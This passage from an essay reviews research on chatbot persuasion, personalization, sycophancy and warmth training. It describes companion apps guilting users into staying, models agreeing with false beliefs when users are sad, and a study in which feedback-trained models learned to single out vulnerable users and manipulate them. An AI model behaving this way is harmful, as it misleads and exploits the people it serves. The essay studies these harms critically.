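The largest test is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025 by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. Its three experiments measured how well 19 language models could persuade 42,357 British adults, many of whom took part more than once, on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who were not exposed to a model's persuasion.

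In some conversations the model had personal information. In the first experiment this was the participant's starting opinion and their written reasons for it. The later experiments added facts such as age, gender, ideology and party. Without personal information, the models shifted opinions by 8.5 points on average. Personalization added 0.43 points, or about 5% of that effect, and no method of personalizing added more than one point. Other changes to the models mattered much more:

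| Change | Additional shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| Using a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |

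The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and these claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. This is a worrying way to change people's minds, but it doesn't require knowing anything about them.

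Hackenburg and colleagues point out that personalization can work only to the extent that people respond differently to the same messages. The same is true of trait tailoring. The small benefit of personalization suggests that people mostly respond alike, at least to political arguments.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), an American study, reached a similar conclusion with far fewer people. It included one experiment on immigration with 1,862 people and another on schools with 1,819. GPT-4 sent some participants a generic message and others a message based on their survey answers. It had six-turn conversations with others, either arguing directly or using motivational interviewing, the method behind one of the therapies in Project MATCH. All four approaches changed opinions, by about 2.5 to 4 points on average, and neither the customized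 messages nor the conversations were clearly better than the generic message.

The researchers designed these experiments to detect differences of two points or more. Detecting an advantage of 0.43 points equally well would have required about 22 times as many people, because (2/0.43)² ≈ 22. Their result therefore makes a large benefit from customization unlikely but is consistent with the small benefit in the British experiments.

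Neither study settles whether personality data could make manipulation easier. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't give their models any personality scores, and both teams studied political opinions. An anxious person deciding late at night whether to buy something might react more strongly to a well-chosen tone than a survey participant discussing school policy would.

### When the topic matters more than the reader

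Xu and colleagues used the Big Five personality traits in three studies with 618 people in China. GPT-4 wrote pairs of messages, one for people who score high on a trait and one for people who score low. Participants said which of the two was more persuasive, then filled in a personality questionnaire.

In the first study, the messages promoted flu vaccination and smartwatches, and matching worked for only one of the four combinations of topic and trait. The researchers noticed that GPT-4 had changed the arguments along with the tone. Its smartwatch message for people low in openness described health data and payments, while the one for people high in openness called the watch "a timepiece of art" and barely described its functions.

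In the next two studies, the researchers told GPT-4 which features to mention in both messages, and the effect of matching became much more reliable. In the third study, the effect was significant in 16 of 18 comparisons, with differences of 0.27 to 0.68 standard deviations between people high and low in the trait. This is good evidence that personality affects which wording people find persuasive.

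But participants also shared strong preferences that depended on the topic. Whatever their own personality, they tended to favor an extraverted message for a music festival and an agreeable one for disaster relief. Xu and colleagues call these shared expectations topic stereotypes, and they often had larger effects than matching did.

Their figures show why a real matching effect can still be useless to a persuader. On average, participants preferred the extraverted festival message by at least 0.65 standard deviations. Even if the gap between extraverts and introverts was 0.68, the largest matching effect in the study, introverts would be about 0.34 below the average and would still prefer the extraverted message by about 0.3. An advertiser who knew everyone's personality should therefore send them all the extraverted message. For bottled water, participants had no clear shared preference,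 so knowing their personality could help.

Xu and colleagues suggest that people have a stereotype of mental health messages too, and expect them to be warm. Making a message less warm to suit someone's personality could therefore be risky, though the researchers didn't test this.

The experiments probably overstate what a chatbot could achieve by matching its messages to users' traits. Participants saw both messages side by side, which made differences in wording easy to notice, and they reported their reactions instead of buying or donating anything. A chatbot would also have to guess those traits, which would reduce the benefit.

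### Pressure on weak points

A manipulator may not need to be convincing or even likeable. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people each talked about a charity with one of eight chatbots. The chatbots were optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational, in every combination. A chatbot's overall personality didn't affect people's decisions about donating. But people who talked to pessimistic chatbots tended to donate more, even though they felt worse, cared less about the cause, and found the chatbot less trustworthy and competent.

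The researchers are concerned that a chatbot could put people in a bad mood to make them comply. The result needs replicating, since it went against their prediction that optimistic chatbots would raise more money. If it holds up, user ratings are a poor safeguard, because a company could collect more money with a chatbot that people trusted less. The study varied only the chatbot's personality and didn't match it to the user's, so it can't show whether anxious people are easier to pressure this way.

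Companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner, are a clearer example of pressure. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 goodbyes to six popular apps. In five of the apps, more than a third of the replies on average were attempts to keep the user from leaving, for instance by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. The sixth, a wellbeing app, never did this. In experiments, such replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. They stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

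These replies work without a personality profile, although one might help an app choose between guilt and curiosity for a particular user. They exploit feelings that most people have, and the apps needed only to recognize a goodbye. This is awkward for supporters of responsiveness, because a chatbot that can recognize when someone needs comfort can also recognize when they are easiest to pressure.

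### Profiles that make models agree

People tend to feel closer to chatbots that mirror them, and some critics fear that a chatbot with information about its users will also tell them what they want to hear. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot as they normally would, sending about 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without information from these conversations, and used another model to judge whether the replies suggested that the person asking had done something wrong.

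Three of the five models became less likely to find fault when they had a memory profile, which is a summary of what the chatbot had learned about the user. This kind of sycophancy rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It didn't change significantly for Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1. Llama 4 Scout did become more sycophantic when it had the user's actual conversations, and even when it had invented ones.

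That last result suggests that a model can become more agreeable without learning anything true about the person. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, October 2026) provides more evidence for this. The team at Meta wrote 3,298 messages in which invented users made doubtful claims, and counted a reply as sycophantic only if it agreed when it should have corrected or questioned the user. Across 14 models, placing the user's profile just before the message raised the rate of sycophantic replies by about 7 percentage points. A past conversation with a different invented user also raised the rate, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly.

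*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether sycophantic replies depended on particular user profiles. Most were to questions that produced sycophancy with most profiles, and only 5.5% were to questions that produced it with a quarter or fewer. The models seem to have become more agreeable with almost everyone, rather than targeting each user's particular weakness.

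A model can flatter any user by approving of what they did, but Jain and colleagues found that models slanted political explanations toward a user's views only when they could infer those views accurately. In those cases, participants' ratings of how well the explanations reflected their perspective rose by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale.

One extreme case shows how much agreement can matter over a long conversation. Axios reports that Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, asked ChatGPT to explain pi and ended up in a delusional spiral, encouraged by its flattery. Steven Adler, a former safety lead at OpenAI, reviewed the transcript and judged that more than 80% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks should have been flagged for excessive validation, unwavering agreement and telling him he was unique. Brooks had no history of mental illness, so a company that looked for vulnerable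 users in medical records or personality scores might not have protected him.

### The cost of warmth

Warmth can also make a model less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used GPT-4o to make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer without changing their content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. Then they asked the original and warm versions of each model questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

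The warm versions gave wrong answers more often, and the difference depended on what else the user wrote:

| User's message | Additional errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question and a sign of sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and deference toward the model | 5.2 |
| Question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

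In one example, a user who has been feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathizes and agrees. Users' sadness significantly changed how much accuracy the models lost through warmth training, but their anger and happiness didn't.

To check that the cause was warmth and not just additional training, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models were about as accurate as the originals, and some were more accurate. Apart from the smallest model on the knowledge test, the warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that relied on those tests could miss the problem.

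This is a serious problem for a rule like the Zurich prototype's, which gives extra comfort to people rated high in neuroticism. These people feel sad more often than others, so they would tend to get the warmest replies when warmth reduces accuracy the most. If a company used a warm model only for them, only they would get the extra errors. Making the same model the default would spread the errors to everyone, so a steady character avoids the problem only if its designers can make it both warm and accurate.

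The prototype changes its tone through instructions rather than training. When Ibrahim and colleagues used instructions to make models warmer, accuracy fell by less than it did with training, and less consistently, though some models still lost more than 10 points when the user stated a false belief. They also note that companies may use more sophisticated training, and that real users may rarely disclose something personal while asking a factual question.

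An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios in November 2025, in comments about a ChatGPT update, that the company can train warmth and sycophancy separately. The statement came months before Nature published this study and was not a reply to it.

The two positions are compatible. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warmth and accuracy may not be independent by default, and they suggest ways to separate them, such as rewarding a model for both or training it on examples of kind disagreement. GPT-5.1, the model OpenAI released that month, was one of the two models that didn't become significantly more sycophantic when given memory profiles. This modestly supports OpenAI's claim, since it shows that a model can have a profile without flattering the user more, but it doesn't show how warmth affected the model's accuracy.

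### Why a poor guess can still help a manipulator

Several of these harms don't depend on trait matching. A profile can make a model more sycophantic even if it is wrong about the user's traits, or if those traits don't affect which style works better. Evidence that matching rarely helps people therefore doesn't show that profiles are harmless, which resolves much of the puzzle.

An inaccurate guess about personality can also be more useful to a manipulator than to a helper. If a chatbot's guesses correlate with neuroticism at 0.4, only about 38% of the users it places in the most neurotic fifth are actually in that fifth. A designer who wants to comfort people has to worry about the other 62%, who may get a style that doesn't suit them.

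A swindler can ignore a chatbot's wrong guesses about who is highly neurotic. Suppose a fraudulent offer fools 5% of people in the most neurotic fifth of users and nobody else. If it went to 1,000 random users, it would reach 200 highly neurotic people and fool 10 of them. If it went to 1,000 users the chatbot had guessed were highly neurotic, it would reach 380 who were and fool 19, nearly twice as many, even though the chatbot was wrong about the other 620.

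Targeting lets a swindler avoid many of the people who wouldn't be fooled and might complain, so it can be useful even though sending the offer to everyone would cost almost nothing. It also makes the harm harder to find in a company's overall figures. If manipulation lowered the wellbeing of 2% of users by a full standard deviation and didn't affect anyone else, the average would fall by 0.02 standard deviations. A trial would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that.

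A small average effect could also hide a large benefit to a few users, so it doesn't by itself make harm more likely than benefit. But it is weak evidence of safety. In late 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users sent messages suggesting heightened emotional attachment to it. Axios notes that ChatGPT has so many users that even percentages this small amount to hundreds of thousands of people. Studies can also miss vulnerable users by excluding them, as Xu and colleagues did with anyone who reported a history of psychiatric disorder.

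A model can learn to single out vulnerable users without being given a personality profile or told to manipulate anyone. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognize them from the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving well with the rest. Because the users were simulated, the study doesn't show how often this happens in products.

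A company's choice of what to reward may therefore matter more than its knowledge of its users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using an AI judge to grade its replies. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the grading criteria emphasized values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony than when they played those values down. The team had chosen values likely to have this effect, and randomly picked values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

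Human raters don't always reward flattery either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in three collections of ratings that people preferred the more agreeable reply only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, often in cases where agreeing was appropriate. But the exceptions are troubling for emotional support. When users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the more agreeable reply was preferred more often, by 23 percentage points. In a collection designed to capture diverse values, with raters from five countries, the less agreeable reply was preferred more often, by 2 points. Training on the Chatbot Arena ratings would teach a model to side with users who were in the wrong, whether or not the company kept profiles of them.
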